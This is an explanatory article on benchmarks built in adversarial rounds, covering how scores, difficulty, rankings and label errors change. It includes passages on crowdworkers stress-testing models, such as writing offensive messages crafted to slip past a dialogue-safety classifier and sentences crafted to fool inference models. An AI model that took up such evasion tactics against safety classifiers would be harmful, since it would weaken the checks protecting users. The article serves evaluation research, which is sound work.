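# How iterative adversarial data collection changes benchmark difficulty and model scores over rounds

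## What is measured when a benchmark is built in rounds

A benchmark is a set of test items with official answers that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Most benchmarks are fixed, meaning that their builders publish the items once and every later model takes the same test. Models can quickly match or beat people on a fixed test. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), models needed about 18 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only about one year to beat people on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Some researchers therefore build benchmarks in rounds. In each round, people or programs search for items that a current model gets wrong, and the builders keep those items. The next round uses a different model, different searchers or different source material.

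Although every round is designed to find failures, scores fall over the rounds for only some models. In *MetaBench-Harness*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rewrite a set of competitive-programming problems over ten rounds, guided by the scores of two models. GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the original problems, 59.1% of an early rewritten set and 29.3% of a late one. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 83.5%, 94.8% and 83.9% of the same sets. The late set was therefore much harder than the original for GPT-5.4 but about equally hard for Claude Sonnet 5, so a conclusion about how the benchmark's difficulty changed would depend on which model was followed.

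### The steps of a round

A round begins with the choice of a target model, whose errors determine which items are kept. A prober, either a person or a program, then writes or looks for items that the target will get wrong. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a sentence. Their crowdworkers wrote ten sentences about a passage, saw the model's prediction after each one, and earned a bonus for every sentence that fooled the model and passed a later check.

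The check matters because a model is also marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Wallace and colleagues had three other workers label each sentence without seeing the writer's answer, and kept the sentence if all three agreed. Otherwise, two more workers labelled it, and it was kept only if four of the five agreed.

The builders then set aside some items from each round for testing, and these form the round set. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which built its dataset in three rounds, included only confirmed failures in its round sets. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), which covers hate speech, also included entries that the target classified correctly. A target's score on its own round set therefore means something quite different in the two datasets.

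Finally, something changes before the next round, usually the target, which the builders retrain on the items collected so far or replace with a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues compared a dynamic target, updated in this way, with a static one that stayed the same throughout. The fooling rate fell over the rounds against the dynamic target and stayed roughly level against the static one. The prober can also change, through practice, new instructions or, if it is a program, new code. So can the pool of passages or images that items come from. In adversarial filtering, a program starts with an existing pool of items and removes those that a model answers correctly, without anyone writing new ones. Meta AI's rule of thumb was to start a new round once newer models correctly answered most or all of the examples that had fooled the old ones.

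### Four numbers

Reports on such benchmarks give several figures that look like measures of difficulty, and they need not move together.

The fooling rate is the share of a prober's attempts that the target gets wrong and that checkers confirm as valid. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) calls it the validated model error rate. Confirmation can lower the rate noticeably. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), people asked a model questions about photographs and claimed to have fooled it with 43.7% of 75,669 questions, but checking lowered the rate to 37.7%. A falling fooling rate means that these probers find this target harder to fool than the last one. It isolates the target's progress only if the probers' skill stays constant, which is rare because people get better at tricking models.

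Effort per confirmed failure can be measured in attempts, minutes or money. It broadly rises as the fooling rate falls, but not in proportion. The workers in *Beat the AI* (2020) wrote reading-comprehension questions against three progressively stronger targets. Before validation, they beat the weakest 59.4% of the time, the middle one 47.1% and the strongest 44.0%. They spent an average of 552 seconds on a task of up to five questions against the weakest, 722 against the middle one and 686 against the strongest. For attempts, Sheng and colleagues report a mean of 5.25 per confirmed failure, but dividing their submitted questions by their confirmed failures gives about 2.7, so the two figures evidently rely on different ways of counting attempts.

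Those two numbers describe the search. To learn about the items, one can score a single unchanged model on each round's set. Most people mean this fixed-model score when they ask whether a benchmark is getting harder.

The newest target's score on its own round set is very different. When the builders keep only the items the target fails, this score is zero or close to it in every round, whatever the items are like. In *Beat the AI*, each target scored exactly 0% on its own set. The researchers then retrained each target on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples, and the copies answered between 11% and 20% of the items exactly right. Sheng and colleagues saw a similar gap, with 10.3% for the target and 26.6% for a copy trained with another random seed, though they had tuned the copy on items from the new dataset, which may account for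 some of the difference. Some of the items a round collects are therefore ones the target failed because of chance variation in its training.

### What "harder" means for an item

The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of models that fail it. If 17 of 20 models miss a question, its difficulty is 0.85. This figure depends on which models are tested. Adding ten stronger models will make most items look easier, even though the items are the same.

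Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, tries to separate the item from the test-takers. Its simplest formula, the Rasch model, gives every model one number for ability and every item one number for difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A model one unit above the item has a 73% chance, and a model two units below it has a 12% chance. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar formula, with an extra slope for each benchmark, to the scores of 179 models on 38 whole benchmarks. They warn that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on those, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve,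 where a hard benchmark and a very hard one produce nearly the same scores. When a round's test set consists of items the target model got wrong, that model's score falls there by design, and most other models' scores often do too.

The formula assumes a single scale of difficulty, the same for all models. A model with higher ability should therefore have a better chance on every item, and no selection of items made without using two models' answers should reverse their order except by luck. Real models do not fit this assumption. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning items. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, yet OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives and Smaug on logical deduction. The formula also assumes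 that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, but statistical tests in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reject this on all eight benchmarks examined. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but use one for simplicity.

### Two models, two rounds

In a hypothetical example, a team builds a benchmark in two rounds. Each round has 100 test items, all confirmed failures of that round's target model. Model A is the target in round 1. The team then retrains A on other items from round 1 to produce model B, the target in round 2.

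| | Round 1 set | Round 2 set | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| Model B | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |

A scores 0% on the round 1 set and B scores 0% on the round 2 set because of the selection rule. B answers 60% of the round 1 set because it has trained on similar items. A answers 30% of the round 2 set because the probers were looking for B's weaknesses, and A does not share all of them. The average score falls from 30% to 15%, so the items got harder, as measured by the share of models that fail. Over the same two rounds, A's score rose by 30 points even though A did not change.

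A leads on round 2 alone, but B leads by two to one on the pooled items. The pooled order also depends on how many items each round contributes. If round 2 had 300 items instead of 100 and the percentages stayed the same, A would lead by 22.5% to 15%. Kiela and colleagues advise scoring models on all rounds, because an improved model may have lost an ability that an earlier round tested. They would also include any good fixed test set and perhaps give recent rounds more weight.

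The fall in the average is weaker evidence than it looks. Without the two zeros, the comparison is between B's 60% and A's 30%. B had been trained on round 1 material and A on neither round, which could explain some or all of the fall. A fairer test needs a model that was not used to select the items and was not trained on either round.

*Learning from the Worst* gives a real example. Its annotators wrote hateful and harmless statements over four rounds. The researchers retrained the target model between rounds, then scored all four versions of it on the sets from all four rounds. The scores below are macro F1, which weights the hateful and harmless classes equally.

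| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Target of round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Target of round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Target of round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Average of the four | 79.6 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 68.1 |
| Fooling rate | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

The average score drops by more than 11 points from the first round set to the last, while the oldest model's score rises by 16. Along the diagonal, where each target is scored on its own round set, scores rise from 44.8 to the mid-70s. These scores are close to 100% minus the fooling rate, as expected when a round set keeps the entries that failed to fool the target.

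Selection cannot explain the whole pattern. The target of round 1 trails the target of round 2 by almost 12 points on the round 2 set but leads it by 3 on the round 3 set, for which neither was the target. If the two models differed only in overall ability, the same one would lead on both sets. A likely reason for the reversal is that new instructions in round 3 had annotators model their entries on real hateful posts, and the round 1 target had trained entirely on existing hate and toxicity datasets. The table therefore mixes the effect of better targets with the effect of different writing.

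### The guessing floor

On a question with four options, random answers score 25% on average. This guessing floor limits how far a score can fall. A model that drops from 60% to 27% over several rounds has almost nothing left to lose, and its score will level off however hard the next round is. The three-parameter formula in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) builds the floor in as a lower limit c, next to a factor a for how sharply the item separates models:

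P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Another remedy is to rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI models, does this. On questions with four options, a raw score of 30% becomes (30 − 25) / (100 − 25), or about 7%.

Selecting questions that a target model gets wrong can push its score below chance, as happened to the later target models in Adversarial NLI. A rebound in the score then means little. Suppose a model guesses at random on 1,000 four-option questions. It misses about 750, and the builders keep only those, so its recorded score on them is 0%. If it guesses again, it scores about 25%, even though neither the model nor the questions have changed.

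The floor can also be higher than the score from blind guessing. On Sheng and colleagues' questions about photographs, always giving the most common answer for the question type (such as "no" for yes/no questions and "2" for number questions) scored 27.4%. Most of the image-and-text models they tested scored between 25% and 29%. Scores that low are of little use for ranking the models, and they could hardly have fallen further in a second round.

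### Why someone has to check the failures

Items with wrong official answers pile up in any collection of failures. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using 50,000 images that people have since relabelled twice. Of all the images, 11.1% carry a wrong label. Among those that 66 image classifiers all got wrong, 61% do. The relation behind this is simple:

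share of wrong labels among kept items = share of wrong labels in the pool × (share of mislabelled items kept / share of all items kept)

The 66 classifiers let through 3.8% of the images. Applying the formula to Guo's figures implies that about 21% of the mislabelled images got through, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Guo also found that the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the share of images let through halves.

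In a benchmark built in rounds, wrong official answers should become a bigger problem as the target model improves. Suppose that 3% of the items the probers write have a wrong official answer, and that the target is always marked wrong on them. If the target also genuinely fails 50% of attempts, about 6% of its apparent failures are answer-key errors. If genuine failures drop to 5% of attempts, that share rises to 38%. Without checking, later rounds would look hard partly because correct answers to some items are marked wrong.

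Besides clerical mistakes, wrong answer keys can come from automatic construction rules, errors copied from older datasets, and questions with no single best answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports finding these three causes by manually inspecting suspicious items from language-model benchmarks.

People checking a valid question may fail to answer it because it is hard. In *Beat the AI*, a question passed if at least one of three other people gave the same answer as its writer. The share that passed was 88.0% for questions written against the weakest model, 85.4% for the next strongest, and 82.6% for the strongest. The researchers acknowledge that the pass rule discards some valid questions. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes placing people and models on the same item response scale to find questions that models fail but skilled people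 can answer.

Human selection seems to reduce labelling errors. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that an older classifier got wrong. Guo applied the same model filter to relabelled images, and 24.1% of the images it kept had wrong labels. For the real ImageNet-A, people also selected clear pictures of single objects. One annotator who could not see the labels estimated that 10% of those in the published set were wrong, no higher than in ImageNet as a whole.

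## Filtering a fixed pool of questions, 2018–2021

Adversarial filtering is the simplest way to build a benchmark in rounds. Each pass over an existing pool is a small round that deletes the items a model can answer. Because filtering adds no new writers or source material, it nearly isolates the effect of selection on scores.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

The term "adversarial filtering" dates from 2018 and at first meant replacing wrong answers rather than deleting questions. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question offers four endings to a caption. In most questions, the right ending comes from the real caption and a language model wrote the other three.

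For every caption, the researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings and used nine at a time. A program trained a classifier on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones, then tested it on the other 20%. In those test questions, the program took wrong endings that the classifier rated below the real one and replaced up to two per question with endings that the classifier rated higher. It then split the questions again and repeated the process. Over many passes, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then removed unsuitable endings. On the finished questions, five people voting together scored 88% and the best model scored 59.2%.

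BERT, a language model that Google released later in 2018, quickly closed that gap, scoring over 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) traced much of this score to the wording of the endings. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it with the start of the caption hidden, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. The SWAG classifiers had checked only stylistic features such as sentence length and common words, and BERT picked up patterns they had missed. The researchers then filtered the old endings again with BERT as the classifier, but its accuracy levelled off at about 75%. Filtering can only select from the existing pool, which had too few wrong endings that BERT would mistake for human writing.

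HellaSwag, the new dataset, used endings generated by OpenAI's GPT, a better text generator, and filtered with BERT-Large, the larger of BERT's two versions. People scored 95.6% on it. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the highest of any model tested, even though the endings had been selected to be difficult for it. Filtering had lowered BERT's accuracy, but it partly recovered as crowdworkers replaced generated endings that seemed realistic.

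The strength of the filter mattered too. When the smaller BERT-Base filtered the questions, BERT-Large scored 63% on the resulting set, before any human checking. Zellers and colleagues concluded that benchmarks should evolve, with each new generation of models serving as the next filter. They also estimated that, without better methods or hardware, matching people on HellaSwag would take more than 100,000 years on one graphics processor. In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021) reported that RoBERTa-Large, an improved version of BERT, scored 84.1% on HellaSwag.

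### How AFLite deletes items

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) deletes whole questions, so it does not need machine-written answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) first used it on fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options. A typical question asks whether the trophy or the suitcase is too large when the trophy will not fit in the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions, about 53,000 of which passed a check by other workers.

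1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and set those aside for good. RoBERTa then turned each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. The program drew 10,000 questions at random, trained a simple linear classifier to predict the right option from the embedding, and tried it on the questions it had not seen. It did this 64 times with different draws.
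3. It gave each question a predictability score, the share of correct answers among the classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. It deleted the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided that they scored at least 75%.
5. It trained new classifiers on what was left and repeated the process, until fewer than 500 questions reached the threshold or no more than 10,000 remained.

In all, 12,282 questions survived. People scored 94.0% on WinoGrande and the best model 79.1%.

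The reasoning behind AFLite is that a linear classifier is too simple to determine which object fits into which, so if it picks the right answer, the embedding probably contains a clue to the answer. In one deleted question, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds one of the two exciting. "Exciting" and "loves" are both positive, so the question can be answered by matching the tone of the words.

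In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to existing datasets. On SNLI, a large collection of natural language inference items, filtering cut the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000 and RoBERTa's score from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on 92,000 items picked at random. When the researchers instead used a single model to delete the most predictable items all at once, leaving a set of the same size, RoBERTa scored 72.1%, almost ten points higher than after AFLite's repeated passes with many classifiers.

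Human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete genuinely easy items along with those that contain a giveaway. A classifier may get either kind right, so predictability alone cannot distinguish them.

### A pool of 1,000 items

A small calculation shows why scores fall steeply at first and then level off. Suppose that a model has a 0.95 chance of answering each of 600 easy items, a 0.5 chance on each of 300 medium items and a 0.1 chance on each of 100 hard items. Every attempt is independent of earlier ones. On each pass a program tests the model once on every remaining item and keeps only the failures. These are the expected results:

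| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Items left | Score if tested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 | 73% |
| After 1 pass | 30 | 150 | 90 | 270 | 42% |
| After 2 passes | 1.5 | 75 | 81 | 157.5 | 30% |
| After 3 passes | 0.1 | 37.5 | 72.9 | 110.5 | 24% |
| After 10 passes | 0 | 0.3 | 34.9 | 35.2 | 10% |

The first pass removes 730 items, the second 112.5 and the third 47. Of the first 730, 570 are easy, so few easy items are left to remove, and each pass changes the mix less than the one before. The model never changes, but its score drops by 31 points, then 12, then 6. The score approaches 10% because eventually only hard items remain, and the model answers one in ten of those correctly.

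The example also shows regression to the mean. The model failed all 270 items that remain after the first pass, so its recorded score on them is 0%. If it took them again, it would score about 42%, because 180 of them are easy or medium items that it happened to miss. Selecting cases for an extreme result also selects some bad luck, which does not repeat. About 31 points of the fall from 73% to 0% therefore reflect a harder mix of items, and the other 42 would disappear on a retest. A later rise from 0% to 42% would not show that the model had improved.

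Some models always give the same answer to a given question, so they would score 0% again on an identical retest. Chance affects their results through training instead, as the retrained copies in *Beat the AI* showed.

AFLite reduces the role of luck by averaging many predictions for each item. At WinoGrande's settings, each item receives about 50 predictions in the first pass. If these were 50 independent attempts by the model in the example, a 75% threshold would mark practically all the easy items for deletion and probably none of the medium ones. The model would then score 40% on the 400 remaining items, and further passes would delete almost nothing. In practice, AFLite runs more passes, partly because it can delete at most 500 items at a time and partly because it trains new classifiers on a changed pool.

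So far, the model being tested has also been the target. An outside model with the same chance as the target of answering each question correctly would also score 42% after one pass. But if its strengths and weaknesses were unrelated to the target's, the 270 remaining questions would be like a random sample to it, and its expected score would not fall. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and their scores drop more when their failures overlap more with the target's.

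### Eighteen targets and four datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this overlap on a large scale. They filtered four datasets, using each of 18 language models in turn as the target. The models ranged from a tiny one trained on a million words to the strongest DeBERTa models. MNLI and SNLI cover natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They then scored all 18 models on every filtered set, averaging over three training runs and three filtering runs.

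They changed AFLite to filter only the test items, whereas Le Bras and colleagues had filtered the training data as well. AFLite's classifiers learned from separate training items. The models under test trained on the unfiltered training data, so any fall in scores came from the choice of test items.

The first pass usually removed more than half of the test items, and later passes removed far fewer. The first pass tended to remove more when the target was stronger. The 1,000-item example shows the same pattern, though the modified program exaggerates the pattern because it didn't limit how many test items a pass could delete.

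Scores fell for nearly every model, and they fell further when the model used for filtering was stronger. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with DeBERTaV3-large. Chance on this three-label task is about 33%. Losses were smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance even under the strongest filters. Phang and colleagues suggest that these datasets were harder to begin with, so the simple classifiers had more trouble picking out the easy items.

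Sets filtered by strong targets were harder for most models, but on three of the four datasets the weakest models scored slightly higher on them than on sets filtered by weak targets. The researchers offer two explanations. A weak target may delete the items that weak models can answer, while a strong target deletes a somewhat different group and leaves some of those items in. Alternatively, weak models may rely on crude rules, such as assuming that a sentence follows from a passage when the two share many words. A weak target would then leave behind the items that break those rules, and weak models would score below chance on them.

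Filtering also selected items on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item, and an item counted only if at least three of them agreed, so agreement could not fall below 60%. The figures for MNLI show how it changed:

| MNLI test items | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|
| Full test set | 88.5% |
| Removed in the first pass | 90–91% |
| Left by the weakest target | 87.2% |
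| Left by the strongest target | 73.2% |

The results on SNLI were similar. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If many were mislabelled, part of the fall in scores would come from errors in the answer key, like those Guo found among the ImageNet pictures that every classifier got wrong. If people legitimately read the items in different ways, it is wrong to score them against a single official answer. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

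### Why the rankings changed

The ranking of the 18 models depended heavily on which of them filtered the dataset. A team choosing between two models could reach opposite conclusions if the same dataset were filtered differently. Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of this result.

One concern is that the selection is unfair. Filtering keeps the questions that the target model gets wrong, so models that share its errors lose more than others. The clearest support comes from models tested on a set filtered with a copy built from the same base model. Nearly all of them ranked several places lower than on the full test set, and none ranked higher.

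The rankings may instead be mostly noise. On MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% after strong filtering. With eighteen models in that range, neighbouring scores are on average 0.6 points apart. If a filtered set held 1,000 items, chance alone would typically move each score by about 1.5 points, so neighbouring models would often swap places even if the filtering affected them all equally. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed well above the floor, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

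Both effects seem to be present. Noise near the floor probably explains much of the reshuffling on MNLI and SNLI, but not why models consistently lost places on sets filtered by their own base. Noise can only lower the top model's rank, but it should move models in the middle up about as often as down. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in a workshop version of the study of the same title, also found unstable rankings with TextFooler, a program that rewords items to mislead a model. They advised researchers to "tread carefully" with all such methods.

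The target model can still come first after filtering. BERT-Large led on HellaSwag, and RoBERTa beat two older models on the SNLI items that it had helped to filter. Both targets were well ahead of most other models before filtering, so their scores could drop more and still be the highest. But among 18 models, many with similar scores, a slightly larger drop lowers the target's rank by several places.

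A much newer experiment shows that a filter can do little against a stronger model. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, saw only the answer options, in eight random orders. Ovcharov deleted the questions that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128. With the question hidden, Haiku's score fell from 38.3% on the full set to 20.4% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5% on them.

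Ovcharov also gave 13 models the full questions, using samples of 400 kept and 200 deleted items. Twelve of them scored between 10 and 28 points lower on the kept items. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on the kept items and 96.0% on the deleted ones. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference, but the filtered test was evidently no harder for this model. Ovcharov tested whether resembling Haiku hurt a model's scores, but only with the question hidden. In that setting, models whose guesses matched Haiku's more often tended to show a bigger drop from the deleted items to the kept ones. The correlation was 0.58 across 11 models, excluding a twelfth that nearly always answered A. This is modest evidence that sharing the target's habits lowers scores on the kept items, even for models from other companies.

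Some recent benchmarks filter questions with a panel of models instead of a single target model, dropping questions that too many of the panel's models answer correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls scoring the same models on the remaining questions circular analysis.

### What a filtered test no longer covers

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object both to filtering and to collecting questions that fool a model. They argue that a reading comprehension test should cover all the skills that reading requires. Keeping only the questions a model fails can remove every question that tests a skill the model already has. A later model could then lack that skill without scoring any lower. Researchers would have an incentive to build models that are "different without being better", since making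 new kinds of errors would raise the score as surely as making fewer.

In an extreme case, filtering could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that a new model fails all 600 easy items in the 1,000-item pool but answers 90% of the medium and hard ones correctly. On the full pool, it scores 36% and the old model scores 73%. On the about 110 items left after three passes, the new model scores 90% and the old model scores 24%.

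Bowman and Dahl would rather make ordinary tests harder, larger and more carefully labelled. They accept that scores on existing tests had little room left to rise. By their own figures, though, relying on size alone would be expensive. Improving from 80% to 81% and from 98% to 98.1% both remove one error in 20, but detecting the smaller gain takes about 100 times as many items as the few thousand needed for the larger one. They estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. They also think occasional contests in which people try to fool several systems could supplement a conventional test.

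One argument for filtering is that a saturated test measures little, however well it covers the subject. If every strong model answers an item correctly, deleting it loses almost no information about which of them is best. Vania and colleagues provide some support for this argument. They fitted an item response formula to the answers of 18 models on 29 datasets, then used it to estimate how much a model slightly better than the best one would improve its chance of success on each item. HellaSwag was among the three datasets with the most items where this improvement was large, while SNLI and MNLI were largely saturated. However, these datasets pose different tasks, so the comparison cannot show how much of HellaSwag's advantage came from filtering.

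A test can also separate strong models without measuring what its builders intended. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash inspect all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. It flagged utterly implausible wrong answers in 85.1% of them and more than one correct answer in 8.0%. When the researchers removed the text that the endings were supposed to continue, or replaced it with meaningless filler, about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. HellaSwag's builders had wanted wrong endings that people would find absurd but BERT would fail to reject, and later models could often reject those endings without the preceding text.

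## Three rounds of human question writing, 2019–2020

Filtering SWAG a second time soon stalled because a filter can only select from existing questions. People writing new questions against a live model don't have this limit. They see how the model responds to each attempt, so they can repeat tricks that work and drop those that fail. Retraining the model on the successful questions makes some of these tricks stop working, and the writers have to find others in the next round. The questions therefore change between rounds both because the model has been retrained and because the writers have gained experience.

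### Build it, break it, fix it

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran three such rounds on detecting offensive messages. They started with a BERT model trained on labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers wrote messages they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger, and tried to make the model mark them as safe. Each worker could score up to five points, with two tries at each. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the model on most of them and started again. From round 2 onwards, a message had to fool both the original model and the newest one.

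Each round's test set mixed 100 of the offensive messages with 900 harmless ones. The researchers scored models by F1 on the offensive class, which combines the share of offensive messages a model catches with the share of the messages it flags that are offensive. A model that catches none scores zero. For comparison, they also had crowdworkers write three batches of 1,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model, and trained other BERT models on those.

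| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained after round 1 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Retrained after round 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Retrained after round 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| Trained on the three batches written without a target | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |

Every score of zero follows from the selection rule. The model retrained after round 1 scores 0.0 on the round 2 set because the writers had to fool that model. It scores 32.1 on the round 3 set, where the writers had to fool its successor instead, but it still caught only 22 of that set's 100 offensive messages.

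The last two rows are better evidence about difficulty, since neither model helped to select any of these messages. After round 3, one model was retrained on equal amounts of data from each round, and it caught 86, 59 and 50 of the 100 offensive messages in rounds 1, 2 and 3. The model trained on the separate batches caught 58, 20 and 8. The later messages were harder for both models, but both were built from BERT and probably shared some of the target models' weaknesses. The biggest drop, between rounds 1 and 2, also coincides with a stricter entry rule, because messages had to fool one model in round 1 and two in round 2. The evidence that round 3 was harder than round 2 is less consistent, since a model trained on just one of the separate batches caught 6 messages in round 2 and 7 in round 3.

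The writers' average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then 1.6, and the share of their messages that passed every model in the loop fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then 18.3%. But they got slightly better at fooling the original model, which stayed in the loop. The share of messages that fooled it, whether or not they passed the other models, rose from 74.3% to 75.8% and then 83.2%. Their style also changed. The share of offensive messages containing profanity, already low at 2.6%, fell to 1.2%, while the share containing "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8%.

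Dinan and colleagues then changed the task. Workers had to continue a conversation with an offensive reply, and the target was the model retrained after all three rounds. The average score rose back to 2.89 points, and 76.8% of messages passed both models. A remark that is harmless by itself can be insulting as a reply, and the target had been trained only on single messages. The earlier drop in the fooling rate applied only to that kind of message, and even the most heavily trained target was easy to fool again when the material changed.

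### How Adversarial NLI was collected

Adversarial NLI used the same cycle as the dialogue study on a larger scale. Nie and colleagues gave each writer a passage of several sentences and one of three labels, which were definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. The writer had to produce a sentence that fit the label but that the target model would label wrongly. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability that the target gave to each label. The writer continued until the target made a mistake or the tries ran out, and earned a bonus for each mistake that other people confirmed.

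Two people checked each apparent model failure. If both agreed with the writer's label, the failure was confirmed, and if they disagreed with each other, a third person decided. When two checkers agreed on a different label, the researchers corrected the item's label and used it only for training. The training data also included sentences that the target model had labelled correctly, but the test sets contained only confirmed failures, with equal numbers of each of the three labels.

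The round 1 target was BERT-Large, trained on the ordinary inference datasets SNLI and MNLI. In round 2 the researchers switched to RoBERTa-Large and added the round 1 data and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to its training. They trained several copies from different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The round 3 targets were RoBERTa models also trained on the round 2 data. Passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds. Round 3 added passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides and an older inference dataset.

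| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent failures | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Confirmed failures | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Mean tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per confirmed failure | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

The confirmed rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, then rose slightly in round 3. It kept falling on Wikipedia passages, so the rise came from the new kinds of text.

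The share of apparent failures that checkers confirmed also fell, from 62% in round 1 to 49% in rounds 2 and 3. Genuine failures became much rarer, while unconfirmed ones only dropped from about 11% of attempts to 9%, as expected if the target model improves and the writers keep making mistakes at a similar rate. The checking seems to have kept most of those mistakes out. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist reviewed all 3,200 items in the development sets held out from each round. The linguist disagreed with the official label on 3.3% of items in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3, so an increase in wrong labels does not explain the low scores on later rounds.

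### Which models found the later rounds harder

Nie and colleagues report that each round was harder than the one before "for all model architectures". They tested eleven versions of three models: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which was never a target. Nine appear below. "Ordinary data" means SNLI and MNLI, and "everything" means those two plus FEVER and all three rounds.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
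|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data (target of round 1) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT, everything | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 (target of round 2) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 (target of round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
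| RoBERTa, everything | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet, everything | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

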